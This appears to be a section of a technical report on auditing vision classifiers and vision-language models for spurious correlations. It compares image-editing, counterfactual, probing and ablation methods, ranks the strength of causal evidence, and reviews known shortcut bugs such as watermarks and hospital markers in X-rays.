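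Each generated picture is new, so the method compares two groups of images instead of one image before and after an edit. Adding a flower to the prompt can also change the fly's size, its pose and the lighting. The auditor can take the label from the prompt, but the generator drew the wrong object 1.45% of the time even when the prompt was unambiguous, which is twice the rate at which the network classified flies on flowers as bees. If the generator drew a bee instead of a fly and the network classified it as a bee, the method would wrongly record an error. The 1.45% is an average that includes other prompts, so it doesn't show that this happened, but a person needs to check the supposed failures.

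Wiles and colleagues checked their results with other generators and with real photographs. With 30 images per prompt from DALL·E 2, adding the flower raised the number classified as bees from none to nine. With 30 photographs per query from Google Image Search, errors rose from none to two for flies on flowers, and from none to four for crayfish in nets. These samples are small. If two errors fell at random among 60 photographs, both would land in the flower group about a quarter of the time. Four crayfish errors would all land in the net group about 6% of the time.

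The search can also miss descriptions that cause more errors. It found green backgrounds for the Persian cat, but when the team tried a cat walking in snow, the rate of misclassification as a snow leopard was five times higher, at 0.016%. The image generator's biases also limit what the search can find. About 9% of the generated crayfish were blue, compared with about one in 10,000 real crayfish.

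### Moving one coordinate of a generator

StyleGAN, a type of generative adversarial network, allows smaller changes to a picture than a new prompt does. It builds a picture from thousands of numbers called channels, many of which mainly control one visible property, such as eyebrow height. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) built a tool called Detect that uses these channels. They tested it mainly on networks that decide whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses.

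Detect first generates a face and estimates how strongly each of StyleGAN's 9,088 channels affects the network's score for glasses. It then shifts the most influential channels one at a time, in the direction that should make the network less confident. A channel counts as influential if

|F(x′) − F(x)| > 0.4 × |F(x)|

where F is the score, x is the original face and x′ is the changed one. A vision-language model then compares the two pictures, with the help of a mask showing where they differ, and judges whether the glasses themselves changed. Detect takes a majority vote over several faces. If the glasses usually stayed the same, it classifies the channel as spurious.

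The team compared two networks with nearly the same test accuracy on glasses, a ResNet50 at 99.70% and a vision transformer at 99.17%. Among the influential channels, 65% were relevant to the task for the ResNet50 and 41% for the transformer. The ResNet50's spurious features included eyebrow height and clothing, while the transformer responded more to face width, lighting and exposure. An auditor who had found the ResNet50's shortcuts couldn't assume that the same probes would work on the transformer. The experiment doesn't show that architecture caused the difference, though, because the team fine-tuned the whole ResNet50 but trained only a new classifier head for the transformer.

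The evidence that each channel changes only one property is mixed. Chen and colleagues chose this set of channels because it scores 0.75 on a measure of how well the generator separates properties, against 0.54 for another common choice, but changing one channel could still affect other properties. For the transformer, the paper lists 39 relevant and 56 spurious channels but only 60 in total, so about 35 seem to be in both groups. This overlap is hard to reconcile with a single majority vote per channel, and may mean that some channels affect the glasses only in certain faces.

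To check the vision-language model, the team compared the answers of several such models with those of 69 paid volunteers. The models were worse at judging whether a change was relevant than at relabelling a picture. Detect keeps the original label whenever the vision-language model finds that the glasses didn't change. If a channel lowers the eyebrows but also makes thin frames fainter, and the vision-language model misses the fainter frames, Detect will report a shortcut when the network just had less evidence of glasses.

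To repair the ResNet50, the team also retrained its final layer on a mix of 80% original photographs and 20% generated faces. Accuracy on held-out generated faces rose from 93.5% to 100%, and accuracy on the ordinary test set stayed at 99.7%. But the generated faces used for training and testing came from the same generator and the same judge, so the result doesn't show that the network improved on real photographs.

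### Searching for a change that flips the answer

The methods so far change a chosen property and record the classifier's output. A visual counterfactual explainer instead looks for a small, realistic change that makes the classifier switch to another class, and a person then names what changed. Many recent versions use a diffusion model to keep the picture realistic and adjust it in many small steps. The slower ones take more than 30 seconds per picture on a high-end processor.

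As in feature visualization, the search can succeed by adding meaningless noise. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, check for this with a second classifier, trained from scratch to imitate the first:

non-adversarial flip rate = share of edited images x̃ for which f(x̃) = y_t and O(x̃) = y_t

Here f is the original classifier, O is its imitator and y_t is the target class. Noise that exploits the exact weights of f will usually fail on O.

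Their method, DiDAE, is much faster because it doesn't search for each picture separately. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, describe the full version. The method starts from z, the image's embedding in a pretrained model such as CLIP. A dictionary of features, for example from a sparse autoencoder, supplies a direction v_k for each feature k. The edit is

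z′ = z + (c′_k − c_k) v_k

where c_k is the amount of the feature in the image and c′_k is the highest or lowest amount found in a set of validation images. A diffusion model then draws the picture for z′, reusing information saved from the original to preserve things like pose and layout. DiDAE produced about 14 pictures a second on a hair-colour task with celebrity photographs, compared with 0.02 for SCE, an older method.

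SCE had the better non-adversarial flip rate on that task, at 96.5% against 58.9%. But it often did this by painting masks and odd textures onto the faces, which fooled both classifiers. The flip rate can therefore rule out some kinds of noise but can't show that an edit is realistic. Bender and colleagues give more weight to how much a classifier improves after retraining on the edited pictures.

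DiDAE can also rank all the features in a dictionary by how many flips they cause. The team counts a flip as verified only if, on the finished picture, the real classifier changes its answer and CLIP detects a change in the intended feature. In a test with lifeboats and fireboats, the team had planted a shortcut based on water jets. A quick calculation predicted 444 flips for the water jet feature, but only 92 passed verification. For another feature, which an automatic labelling tool had named "hertfordshire", it predicted 309 flips and only four passed.

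Verification shows that an edit changed the intended feature, but not that everything else stayed the same. For example, DiDAE found a shortcut based on rail tracks, which the team believes is new, in a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars using features from DINOv3, a recent vision transformer. The edits often redrew the whole scene, and some left an empty track with no car, which the classifier still called a freight car. Neither label is right for those pictures, so they show that tracks alone can trigger the "freight car" label, but not that adding tracks to a picture of a passenger car would cause an error. Among real photographs with tracks, the classifier mislabeled only one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars.

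### Replacing objects to test vision-language models

A vision-language model can answer questions about any object in a scene, so one edit can test several associations. In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced objects in ordinary photographs with unlikely ones and asked models what was there. In one example, a bear replaces a person on skis, and the model then fails to recognise the skis.

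Their pipeline picks an object to replace and a second object that often appears with it. It then lists objects that rarely appear with the second one, and the model Gemini chooses a replacement that would fit the scene. Another program outlines the original object, the pipeline enlarges the outline slightly, and an image generator fills the area with the replacement. After discarding poor edits by hand, the team had 1,387 edited images made from 757 originals. They asked nine models "Is there {object} in this image?" and computed three measures:

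- The context measure is the fall in accuracy on the second object, which should still be in the picture.
- The absent-object measure is the rise in accuracy on objects that aren't in either picture but usually accompany the one removed. A rise means that the original object had been prompting false reports.
- The hallucination rate is the share of inserted objects that the model fails to report.

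The team treats the first two as estimates of an average causal effect. Context accuracy fell for every model, by 1.8 to 8.1 points. Accuracy on absent objects changed most for Kimi-VL, rising from 75.2% to 85.4%. A general tendency to answer "no" to edited pictures could also cause both changes, but Kimi-VL still recognised 92.6% of the inserted objects, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

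The third measure is harder to interpret because some models answer "no" more often than others regardless of the picture. The table compares this measure with the share of context objects each model missed in the unedited photographs.

| Model | Fall in context accuracy | Context objects missed, unedited | Inserted objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 4.5 points | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 2.8 points | 11.1% | 29.3% |
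| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.8 points | 30.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 points | 20.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.1 points | 18.1% | 21.4% |

Xu and colleagues cite Qwen2.5-VL's high rate as a sign that newer models can be more prone to spurious correlations. But the model missed ordinary objects slightly more often than inserted ones, so its high rate probably reflects a general tendency not to report objects. InternVL2.5 better fits their claim, because it missed inserted objects more than twice as often as ordinary ones. All of these models are now old, and the results may not apply to current ones.

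Besides filtering the images manually, the team used CLIP to check that the replacements had worked. In the edited area, the average similarity to the name of the removed object fell from 26.5 to 22.4, and the similarity to the name of the new object rose from 20.6 to 27.5. This confirms that the objects were usually swapped, but it doesn't check the rest of the picture. The context measure depends on the second object surviving intact, and the enlarged outline could easily cut into it. If a bear's paw covers most of the skis, a model may miss them because they are hidden. Replacing the skier with another skier, using the same outline and generator, would show how much of the drop in recognition of the skis comes from the repainting.

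## Showing that an association causes the failure

An auditor who has tested a suspicious feature with pasted or edited pictures may want to report that it causes the network's failures. That report would combine three claims:

- The network represents the feature, so its activations differ between pictures with the feature and pictures without it.
- The feature changes the output. If someone adds or removes it and leaves the rest of the picture alone, the network's answer changes.
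- The feature explains failures in use. Some errors on ordinary pictures would not have happened without it.

Evidence for one claim may be weak evidence for the others. A network can represent an object's colour without using it to compute an answer. A feature can also have a large effect on the answer but cause very few errors because it is rare. Suppose one bee photograph in 100,000 contains a traffic light, and the light changes the answer from "bee" to "fly" in 60% of those photographs. The light then causes six errors per million bee photographs. If the network misclassifies 10% of bee photographs anyway, the light accounts for six of about 100,000 errors.

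### The average causal effect

The average causal effect of a feature is the mean difference in a network's output with and without the feature, other things equal. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, write it as follows:

average causal effect = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the network's output for image I, such as its confidence in "bicycle", and E is the mean over many images. The term do(C = 1) means adding feature C to an image, whatever else the image contains, and do(C = 0) means removing it. Without the "do", the formula would compare images that already have the feature with images that don't, and these may differ in many other ways.

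For example, cars and bicycles often appear in the same street photographs. A network that recognises bicycles only by their own parts will still give pictures with cars a higher average "bicycle" confidence, because more of those pictures contain bicycles. Editing out the cars would not change its outputs, so the average causal effect of cars is zero.

Goyal and colleagues demonstrated the problem using a network that separates horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training pictures, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour, and recolouring a bar did not change its answer. But TCAV, a popular interpretability method, gave colour an importance score of 1.0. TCAV finds a direction in the activations that separates pictures with a concept from pictures without it, then measures how the output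 responds to a small step in that direction. The team thinks the correlation between colour and orientation probably caused this error. A direction meant to represent "green" can easily include some of "vertical".

The network's part of the calculation is exact, because the network always gives the same output for the same picture. Making the second picture is the hard part. The definition assumes that the auditor can change one feature and keep all the others, which is impossible when features exclude each other. For example, an auditor can't cover an apple with a hand and keep the apple's bruise visible. The result also depends on how the auditor makes the change. Pasting a cut-out car into a street scene may affect the network differently from photographing the same street with a car parked in it.

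A copy/paste success rate is an average causal effect in which f(I) is 1 if the network gives the target class and 0 otherwise. But it measures the effect of the entire paste, and the named feature is only one part of that.

Averages can also hide large effects. If a feature raises the network's confidence on half the pictures and lowers it by the same amount on the other half, the average effect is zero. The auditor should therefore calculate the effect separately for each source class and measure how much it varies between pictures.

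### Features that a network represents but does not use

A common way to check whether a network represents a feature is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from a layer's activations whether the feature is present. If the probe does well, the feature is decodable from that layer. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors often mistake decodability for evidence that the network uses the feature.

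In one test, researchers trained a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, to classify skin lesions. None of the training pictures showed a microscope lens, so the network could not have learned to rely on one. For the audit, the researchers added an artificial lens to more and more of the melanoma pictures, raising the correlation between lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The probe's score for the lens rose with the correlation and reached 12% of the total for all the concepts tested. The score can rise even if the activations contain no trace of the lens, because when nearly every melanoma picture has a lens, any sign of melanoma also predicts the lens.

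Rane and colleagues' method, ICON, considers all the concepts together, along with the correct diagnosis. It first looks for a weighted combination of concepts and a weighted combination of the layer's units that vary together as strongly as possible. It then removes this shared pattern from the data and repeats the search. Within each combination, it puts the concepts in order of weight and gives each one credit only for variation that the concepts ahead of it have not explained:

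importance of concept k = Σ_i ‖γ_i‖² × ΔSS_ik / Var(H)

- Var(H) is the total variance of the layer's activations.
- γ_i measures how strongly each unit in the layer follows combination i.
- ΔSS_ik is the extra variance in combination i that concept k explains.

Suppose melanoma explains 60% of the variance in some combination of units, and the lens has a correlation of 0.9 with melanoma but no effect of its own. A method that tested the lens alone would attribute 0.9² × 60%, or about 49%, of the variance to it. ICON would account for melanoma first and attribute none of the variance to the lens.

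In the lens experiment, ICON put the lens's share below 1% in the last two layers. Its scores showed that the early layers encoded the lens, as expected of anything visible in the picture, but the later layers filtered it out. In a second network, trained with the lens on 40% of melanomas, the lens's share stayed large up to the final scores.

Rane and colleagues assume that the lens has no true importance for the first network because its training images contained no lenses. This is reasonable but not certain, since an unfamiliar object can still change a network's output. They could have checked this by comparing the network's outputs on the same pictures with and without the lens. The stronger test of ICON used simulated images, in which the team could change every concept and so knew its true importance. ICON's error in the penultimate layer was 0.22, against 0.39 for the best of seven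 other methods.

If a network uses two correlated features, ICON credits the stronger one with everything they share, so the weaker one may look unimportant. The team describes the method as observational and recommends following it with targeted tests.

A high ICON score also doesn't measure harm. When the team trained a network with the lens on 90% of melanomas, the lens accounted for 43% of what the listed concepts explained in the final scores. Removing the lens from the test pictures lowered balanced accuracy by 7.0 points. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each of the nine diagnoses, and only melanoma pictures had the lens. The whole drop therefore came from melanomas, and the share of them that the network recognised must have fallen by roughly 60 points, far more than an auditor would guess from the average alone.

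### What a patch contains besides the named feature

Casper and colleagues (2021) use the term "hidden motifs" for patterns in a synthetic patch that fool the network but that a person overlooks. Pasting a traffic light beside the bee showed that such a motif can't fully explain the "fly" answers.

The photograph doesn't prove that the coloured circles cause the failure, because a traffic light also has a dark casing, straight edges and strongly saturated colours. The auditor could paste in coloured balls without a casing, then a traffic light converted to grey. If the circles are responsible, the balls should cause the failure and the grey light should not. If the grey light causes it just as reliably, colour is not the cause.

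The best control for the side effects of pasting, such as hard edges, is a matched patch, which has the same size, position, brightness and background as the original patch but lacks the feature. Suppose the network classifies 4% of photocopiers as printers before pasting and 40% after the auditor pastes in a photograph of a cat on a sofa. If the auditor then paints out the cat and the rate falls to 28%, the cat accounts for only 12 points of the 36-point increase. The other 24 come from the sofa, the edges or the patch hiding part of the photocopier.

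Casper and colleagues also give an example of target-like pictures getting past SNAFUE's filter. In an attack meant to make the network classify hippopotamuses as Indian elephants, several patches showed African elephants. Because the pictures did contain an elephant, the network's error shows only that it confuses two kinds of elephant, which isn't evidence about how it classifies hippopotamuses.

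In other cases, the patches shared several features. The redbone and vizsla patches shared five, including brown animals and green grass. A vizsla is a brown dog, so some of these patches may also have worked by resembling the target.

To separate the effects of the five features, the auditor needs patches that contain only some of them, such as grass without an animal, or a white cat on a blue blanket. There are 32 combinations, but the auditor can start with eight, chosen so that each feature appears in four of them. The effect of grass is the average result for the four combinations with grass minus the average for the four without. With so few combinations, the combined effect of two features can look like the effect of a third, so the auditor should confirm the result with new patches.

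For damselflies and dragonflies, the successful patches had nothing obvious in common, so the auditor has a list of pictures that fool the network but no association to test.

### Enough to cause the error, but not needed for it

Adding a feature tests whether it is sufficient to cause an error in a given setting, while removing it tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give very different results when the network has learned more than one cue.

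Suppose the packing plant's inspection bench has a blue tray and a lamp that leaves a bright reflection on the apples. The network has learned to treat either one as a sign of bruising. It gives these answers for sound apples:

| Cues in the picture | Share called bruised |
|---|---|
| Blue tray and reflection | 90% |
| Blue tray only | 88% |
| Reflection only | 87% |
| Neither | 5% |

Adding the tray to pictures that have neither cue raises the error rate by 83 points. Removing it from pictures that have both lowers the error rate by only 3 points, because the reflection still triggers the wrong answer. An auditor who tried only the removal would probably conclude that the tray doesn't cause the errors.

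The average causal effect therefore depends on the pictures as well as the network. If 80% of the plant's pictures contain the reflection, the tray's average effect is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 83, or 19 points. In a plant without the lamp, the same tray and network would give an average effect of 83 points.

When removing a feature changes nothing, the auditor should look for other cues in the pictures and remove them together. Until then, a feature that had a strong effect when added can't be ruled out as a cause. Sometimes removing a feature has an effect but adding it doesn't. If the tray caused errors only when the reflection was present, adding the tray to pictures without the reflection would do nothing, but removing it from real failures would correct them.

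### When a third factor explains the errors

Methods that search for groups of difficult pictures usually start with a comparison of error rates. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), which deals with medical images, defines an "error attribute" as one whose presence makes the error rate much higher within a class:

e(class y with the attribute) ≫ e(class y without the attribute)

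where e is the error rate. This is a good way to find where a network fails, but the attribute may have nothing to do with the cause.

Suppose the packing plant photographs 40,000 sound apples, and a gloved hand appears in 5% of the pictures. The network wrongly calls the apple bruised in 30% of the pictures with a hand, but in only 6.6% of the others. It makes 600 errors on the 2,000 pictures with a hand and 2,508 on the rest. At the lower error rate, the pictures with a hand would contain only 132 errors, so the hand seems to explain 468 of the 3,108 errors, or 15%.

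But the night shift works in dimmer light, and its staff more often hold the apples in place. Of the pictures with a hand, 75% are dim, compared with 10% of those without one. Splitting the pictures into dim and bright groups changes the result.

| Pictures | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, dim | 1,500 | 585 | 39% |
| No hand, dim | 3,800 | 1,482 | 39% |
| Hand, bright | 500 | 15 | 3% |
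| No hand, bright | 34,200 | 1,026 | 3% |

At each level of brightness, the hand makes no difference to the error rate, so it explains none of the errors. Dim light is a confounder, a third factor that occurs with both the hand and the errors and makes the hand look like the cause.

If the dim pictures had an error rate of 3%, the plant would avoid 1,908 errors, or 61% of the total. This doesn't show that dim light causes those errors, because the comparison has the same weakness as the first. The night shift might also handle a different variety of apple, and the variety could be causing the errors. The auditor could test the effect of light alone by darkening bright pictures.

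We can't use the table to rule out the hand as a cause of errors without knowing something about how the pictures were taken. Suppose the lighting is the same on both shifts, and the pictures with a hand are dim because the hand casts a shadow on the apple. The numbers in the table could be the same, but the hand would now cause errors through its shadow. Comparing pictures of equal brightness would hide this effect. An auditor should match pictures on things that could influence the feature, such as the shift, and not on things that the feature produces.

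Often nobody has recorded the confounder. Goyal and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every factor that links a concept to the rest of a natural image, so they prefer to change the image directly.

Matching can also fail when the data contain no suitable comparison. Rane and colleagues had this problem with a network that estimates a person's age from a brain scan. A probe ranked employment status as the most important concept after age, perhaps only because retired people tend to be older. To test such concepts, they built pairs of test sets with the same mix of ages. In one set, the concept kept its usual correlation with age, and in the other it had almost none. If the network used the concept as a substitute for age, its error should be larger in the second set.

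For the six concepts that the team could test this way, the average error changed by no more than 0.069 years, compared with an overall error of 2.89 years, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The team couldn't build the sets for employment status, the concept the probe ranked as most suspect, because the youngest age groups had no retired people. A separate statistical test that allowed for age and the other concepts found no significant dependence on employment status. This is some evidence against the probe's finding, but it is less direct than the test used for the other six concepts.

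*CB-SLICE* (2026) presents a method that describes groups of errors with keywords, and tests whether the keywords explain the errors' causes. It uses datasets such as Waterbirds, where researchers already know which pairings of bird and background cause errors. This is a useful check on the method, but an auditor with a new dataset doesn't have that knowledge and needs to alter the pictures to test what causes the errors.

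### Switching off an internal unit

Ablation avoids the problems of pasting and editing because it changes the network rather than the picture. The auditor switches off a unit that seems to represent the feature and checks whether the error disappears. In the test with graffiti and freight cars described earlier, the network confused the two less often after a sparse autoencoder feature was switched off.

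The method depends on the unit responding to the feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, examined cases in which it doesn't. He built a toy network that compresses 32 known features into eight numbers and represents 22 of them well, then trained sparse autoencoders to recover the features. For each feature, he found the autoencoder unit whose direction matched best and counted it as a match if the absolute cosine similarity was at least 0.90, so units pointing in the opposite direction could also count. He then gave the network inputs containing only that feature and checked whether the matched unit became active.

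Some units never activated. Bal calls these causally inert, because switching off a unit that is already at zero can't change anything. In his final tests, a good autoencoder matched all 22 features, of which two were inert. A deliberately degraded one matched 18, of which three were inert.

According to the abstract, a much higher share of the features that passed the 0.90 test were inert, up to 77%. This figure comes from an earlier run of the degraded autoencoder, in which 17 of 22 best-matching units never activated. But the paper identifies only one of those 17 as having passed, so the 77% includes many poor matches. The share of features that passed also rose from about 11% in the earlier experiments to 82% (18 of 22) in the final ones, with the same settings. The precise rates therefore mean little, but the paper shows that a nearly perfect match can be inert.

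In the good autoencoder, this happened because the toy network had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions, and the autoencoder used one unit for each pair. The unit could not take negative values, so it responded to one feature and stayed at zero for the other. The match for the inert feature was still better than 0.999 because the test ignored the sign.

Switching off such a unit doesn't change the inert feature's output, but forcing the unit to a negative value does. In one case, this changed the inert feature's output about 310 times as much as it changed the other features' outputs on average. An ablation that has no effect therefore doesn't rule out that the direction influences the output.

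Bal also tested 83 concepts in one layer of GPT-2 small, an old language model. Only seven passed a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of those was inert. The work is by a single independent researcher and includes no vision networks, so an auditor can't use it to estimate how often the problem will occur in practice. But it suggests a check that takes very little effort. Before switching off a unit, the auditor should run some pictures with the feature through the network and count how often the unit is active. If it never is, an ablation that changes nothing is not evidence that the network ignores the feature.

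Inert units are a problem only for ablations that have no effect. When an ablation corrects an error, the unit mattered, but it may represent more than its label describes. A unit labelled "graffiti" might also respond to rust or bright lettering, and the auditor would need pictures of each to find out which caused the error.

### Ranking the evidence

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts interpretability evidence using computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between association, intervention and counterfactuals. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Ablation counts as an intervention.

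An auditor also has to consider how closely a test resembles the failures that matter. The ranking below, which is this report's own, takes both into account. It runs from the weakest to the strongest evidence that a feature explains failures in use.

| Evidence | What it supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are more common with the feature | The feature is worth testing | A confounder causes the errors |
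| Ablation corrects the error | The network uses whatever the unit represents | The unit represents something else as well |
| The feature causes errors when pasted in, and a matched patch doesn't | Adding the feature can cause the error | The combination may never occur in use |
| Errors fall after retraining without the cue | The network learned the link from the training data | Retraining changed other things too |
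| A prediction succeeds on fresh natural images | The errors occur in ordinary pictures | An unrecorded confounder remains |
| Removing the feature corrects natural failures, and a control edit doesn't | Those failures needed the feature | The edit changed something else |

Rane and colleagues used retraining to test a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans. The network was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sex was correlated with binge drinking in the data, and ICON identified it as a shortcut. When the team trained another network on a sample of about the same size without this correlation, accuracy fell to 53.3%, a loss of about two thirds of the original network's advantage over guessing.

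This is good evidence that the accuracy depended on the correlation with sex. But the team tested each network on people sampled the same way as its training data, so both the network and the test changed. Running the original network on the balanced group would show more directly how much it relied on sex. Training results also vary by chance, so an auditor should retrain several times both with and without the cue. The team trained five versions of each network, and the accuracies varied by only about half a point.

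Testing a prediction on new natural images still compares pictures that differ in many ways. This test ranks above the pasting test only if the auditor already has evidence from an intervention, states the expected wrong answer in advance, and matches the pictures for likely confounders. Even then, someone more worried about hidden confounders than about unnatural pictures could reasonably rank the pasting test higher.

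Testing the prediction doesn't take many pictures if the effect is large. About 60 pictures with the feature and 60 without it give roughly an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between error rates of 30% and 10%. An effect that is strong in artificial scenes may be much weaker in real pictures. For example, rail tracks triggered "freight car" in generated pictures but rarely did so in real pictures of passenger cars.

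Removing the feature from natural failures comes closest to showing the third claim, because it starts with real errors. It needs a control, since the network already gets these pictures wrong and almost any edit will seem to help by correcting a few of them. In the example with the gloved hands, the auditor could paint the hand out of the 600 misclassified pictures, then return to the originals and repaint an area of the same size beside the apple. If the first edit corrects 66 pictures and the second corrects 60, removing the hand has corrected only 6 more pictures than repainting alone, or 1% of the failures.

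The auditor can test the dim light in the same way. If it is the cause, brightening the 585 dim failures should correct about 540 of them, leaving dim pictures with the same 3% error rate as bright ones. The auditor should also brighten the dim pictures that the network got right. If brightening corrects 540 errors but creates 500 new ones, the test is only weak evidence that dim light causes the failures.

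## Bugs that have been found

Few published findings have the strongest evidence in that ranking. Many are based on pasted patches, a drop in accuracy at another hospital, or a unit that was active when the network made a mistake. The further evidence a finding needs depends partly on the kind of fault.

### Objects that often appear together

Casper and colleagues found two faults in their ImageNet ResNet18 that they attribute to biased data. Pasting in photographs of cats made the network classify envelopes as cartons, and pasting in photographs of young children made it classify tandem bicycles as tricycles. They used SNAFUE both to identify these possible faults and to test them. Biased data is a plausible explanation, since cats often sit in cardboard boxes and children ride tricycles.

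There is fairly good evidence that pasting in these photographs causes the errors, because several different photographs tended to work at random positions. But the paper gives success rates only for whole experiments, not for these two faults, and the team didn't use matched patches. Cats also made the same network classify photocopiers as printers. The network may have learned separate links from cats to cartons and to printers. But each error confuses two similar classes, so a cat may just hide enough of the object to make the network choose the wrong one.

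One could test whether biased data is the cause by counting the cats in ImageNet's roughly 2,600 training pictures of cartons and envelopes. If cats are no more common among the cartons than among the envelopes, biased data is probably not the cause. The link between firemen and fire trucks that Păduraru and colleagues found is a better-tested fault of this kind, because they also tested the peafowl without the firemen.

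Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025) report in *BlueGlass* a suspect association in Grounding DINO, a model that draws boxes around the objects named in a text prompt. They trained a sparse autoencoder on one of the model's later layers and, for each unit, looked at the 64 boxes that activated it most in a standard collection of everyday photographs. One unit responded to hands and was often active when the model reported a knife or a mobile phone, sometimes when the object was missing or too unclear to identify. They conclude that the model might sometimes use the hand as a shortcut for detecting these objects.

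This is weak evidence of a cause. People usually hold phones in their hands, so a unit for hands would be active during many correct phone detections even if it had no effect on them. The false detections are more informative, but the paper doesn't include a count of them. BlueGlass has a component for changing a model's activations, so the obvious next step is to switch the unit off and count how many false and correct knife detections disappear.

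CLIP has similar associations with backgrounds. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, found that one CLIP model recognised a water ouzel, a bird that lives along streams, by the water around it. The answer was correct, so an auditor who looked only at errors would have missed this. Their method groups the squares of an image that have similar activations, blocks the model from using each group in turn, and measures how far the similarity between the image and the class name falls.

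The team used this method to sort the model's mistakes on ImageNet, attributing about 9% to the background and 47% to confusion between classes that look alike. Backgrounds had a larger effect when the team changed them with an image editor. Placing objects from 33 classes in 20 settings each lowered accuracy by an average of 24 points.

These results are compatible, because most ImageNet photographs show objects in their usual surroundings. The sorting method may also undercount background errors. If CLIP classifies a swan on a railway track as a goose because there is no water, it may still be using the bird to reach that answer, so the method would count the error as a confusion between birds. The 24-point drop may be too high, since the editor could have damaged some of the objects.

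### Features that a network treats as equivalent

Casper and colleagues attribute three more faults to the ResNet18's internal representations. The network equated black and white birds with killer whales, parallel lines with spatulas, and red or orange cars with fiddler crabs. The evidence is the same type as for the cats and children, and the paper again gives no separate success rates.

The spatula link has some independent support, since one of the practitioners who tried Barlow noticed that zebra patterns and spatulas shared features. But many spatulas have parallel slots, so stripes are partly valid evidence for that class. The network's error may be relying on them too heavily, as the ResNet50 did with buckles on purses.

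Pasting can't show whether the network represents two features in the same way. An auditor could test this by training a simple classifier on the network's penultimate-layer activations to separate photographs of black and white birds from photographs of killer whales. If the classifier fails, the network has probably merged the two. If it succeeds, the network represents the difference, and the fault is in how the final layer uses it. The auditor should choose photographs with similar backgrounds, or the classifier might just separate sky from sea.

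### Marks left by the people who made the pictures

The best-known shortcut in image classification comes from PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs used for a recognition contest. The photographs were downloaded automatically from Flickr, and many of those showing horses carried a copyright watermark. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that a classifier learned to recognise horses by this watermark, boats by water and trains by rails. The contest's organisers and participants had overlooked the watermarks for years.

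*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) calls such classifiers "Clever Hans predictors", after a horse that became famous around 1900 because it could supposedly count.

An attribution map that highlights the tag in a single test image can be enough to suspect that the classifier uses it. Together with the known artefact in the data, such maps are good evidence that it does, but they don't show how many errors the tag would cause elsewhere. A direct test is to paint the tag out of horse pictures and add it to pictures of other things. This works better for a tag than for most features, because painting over a small mark in a corner hides almost nothing else.

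In medical images, the marks often come from a particular hospital or machine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test how well networks perform on images from hospitals they weren't trained on. Two years later, many teams reported that their networks accurately detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave and colleagues (2020) trained their own networks to find out which image features such networks use.

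One team's networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources as the training data but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Networks trained on a dataset from a single region had the same problem, although the team had expected such a dataset to contain fewer shortcuts. The team used explanation methods and generative adversarial networks to look for the cause, as *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* lists some of the cues they identified, including markers for the left or right side of the body, annotations and image borders.

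In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) also found that networks were accurate on X-rays from familiar sources but performed poorly on those from new ones. They suggest that the networks used differences in X-ray machines or patient positioning.

A large drop in performance at another hospital shows that some of what a network learned doesn't carry over, but it doesn't identify the cue responsible. If one hospital treats sicker patients, even a network that looks only at the lungs could do worse at another. The explanation methods provide separate evidence that the network uses the side markers, but the loss of half the performance reflects all the differences between the hospitals. An auditor could estimate the effect of the markers alone by covering them in X-rays from the original hospital and, as a control, covering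 a different part of each image.

Ink on the skin can cause errors in networks that classify skin images. Doctors often mark a suspicious mole before removing it, so ink can become associated with cancer in the training pictures. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* cites a study in which a network classified several benign moles as more serious when there were skin markings beside them. This significantly reduced its specificity, the share of benign moles it classifies correctly.

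The network in the citing paper had the different task of distinguishing invasive melanomas from those confined to the top layer of skin. All the lesions needed surgery, so the network couldn't use ink to tell harmless lesions from cancers. But the paper notes that a theoretical risk remains, because doctors may have marked the more suspicious-looking lesions differently.

A more recent medical example is the chest fat in Kang and colleagues' mammograms (2026). Their token-removal test is evidence that the networks used those areas, but not that the fat led to wrong diagnoses.

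### Written words

CLIP learned from captioned images, so it can connect a written word in a picture with the thing the word names. Goh and colleagues reported in 2021 that written text can override the object in the picture. For example, CLIP can misclassify a piece of fruit if a label on it has the wrong name.

The problem persists in the CLIP models that Dreyer and colleagues tested in 2025. Simple classifiers trained on the same image activations were less affected by written words, so the fault seems to lie partly in how CLIP matches images to class names.

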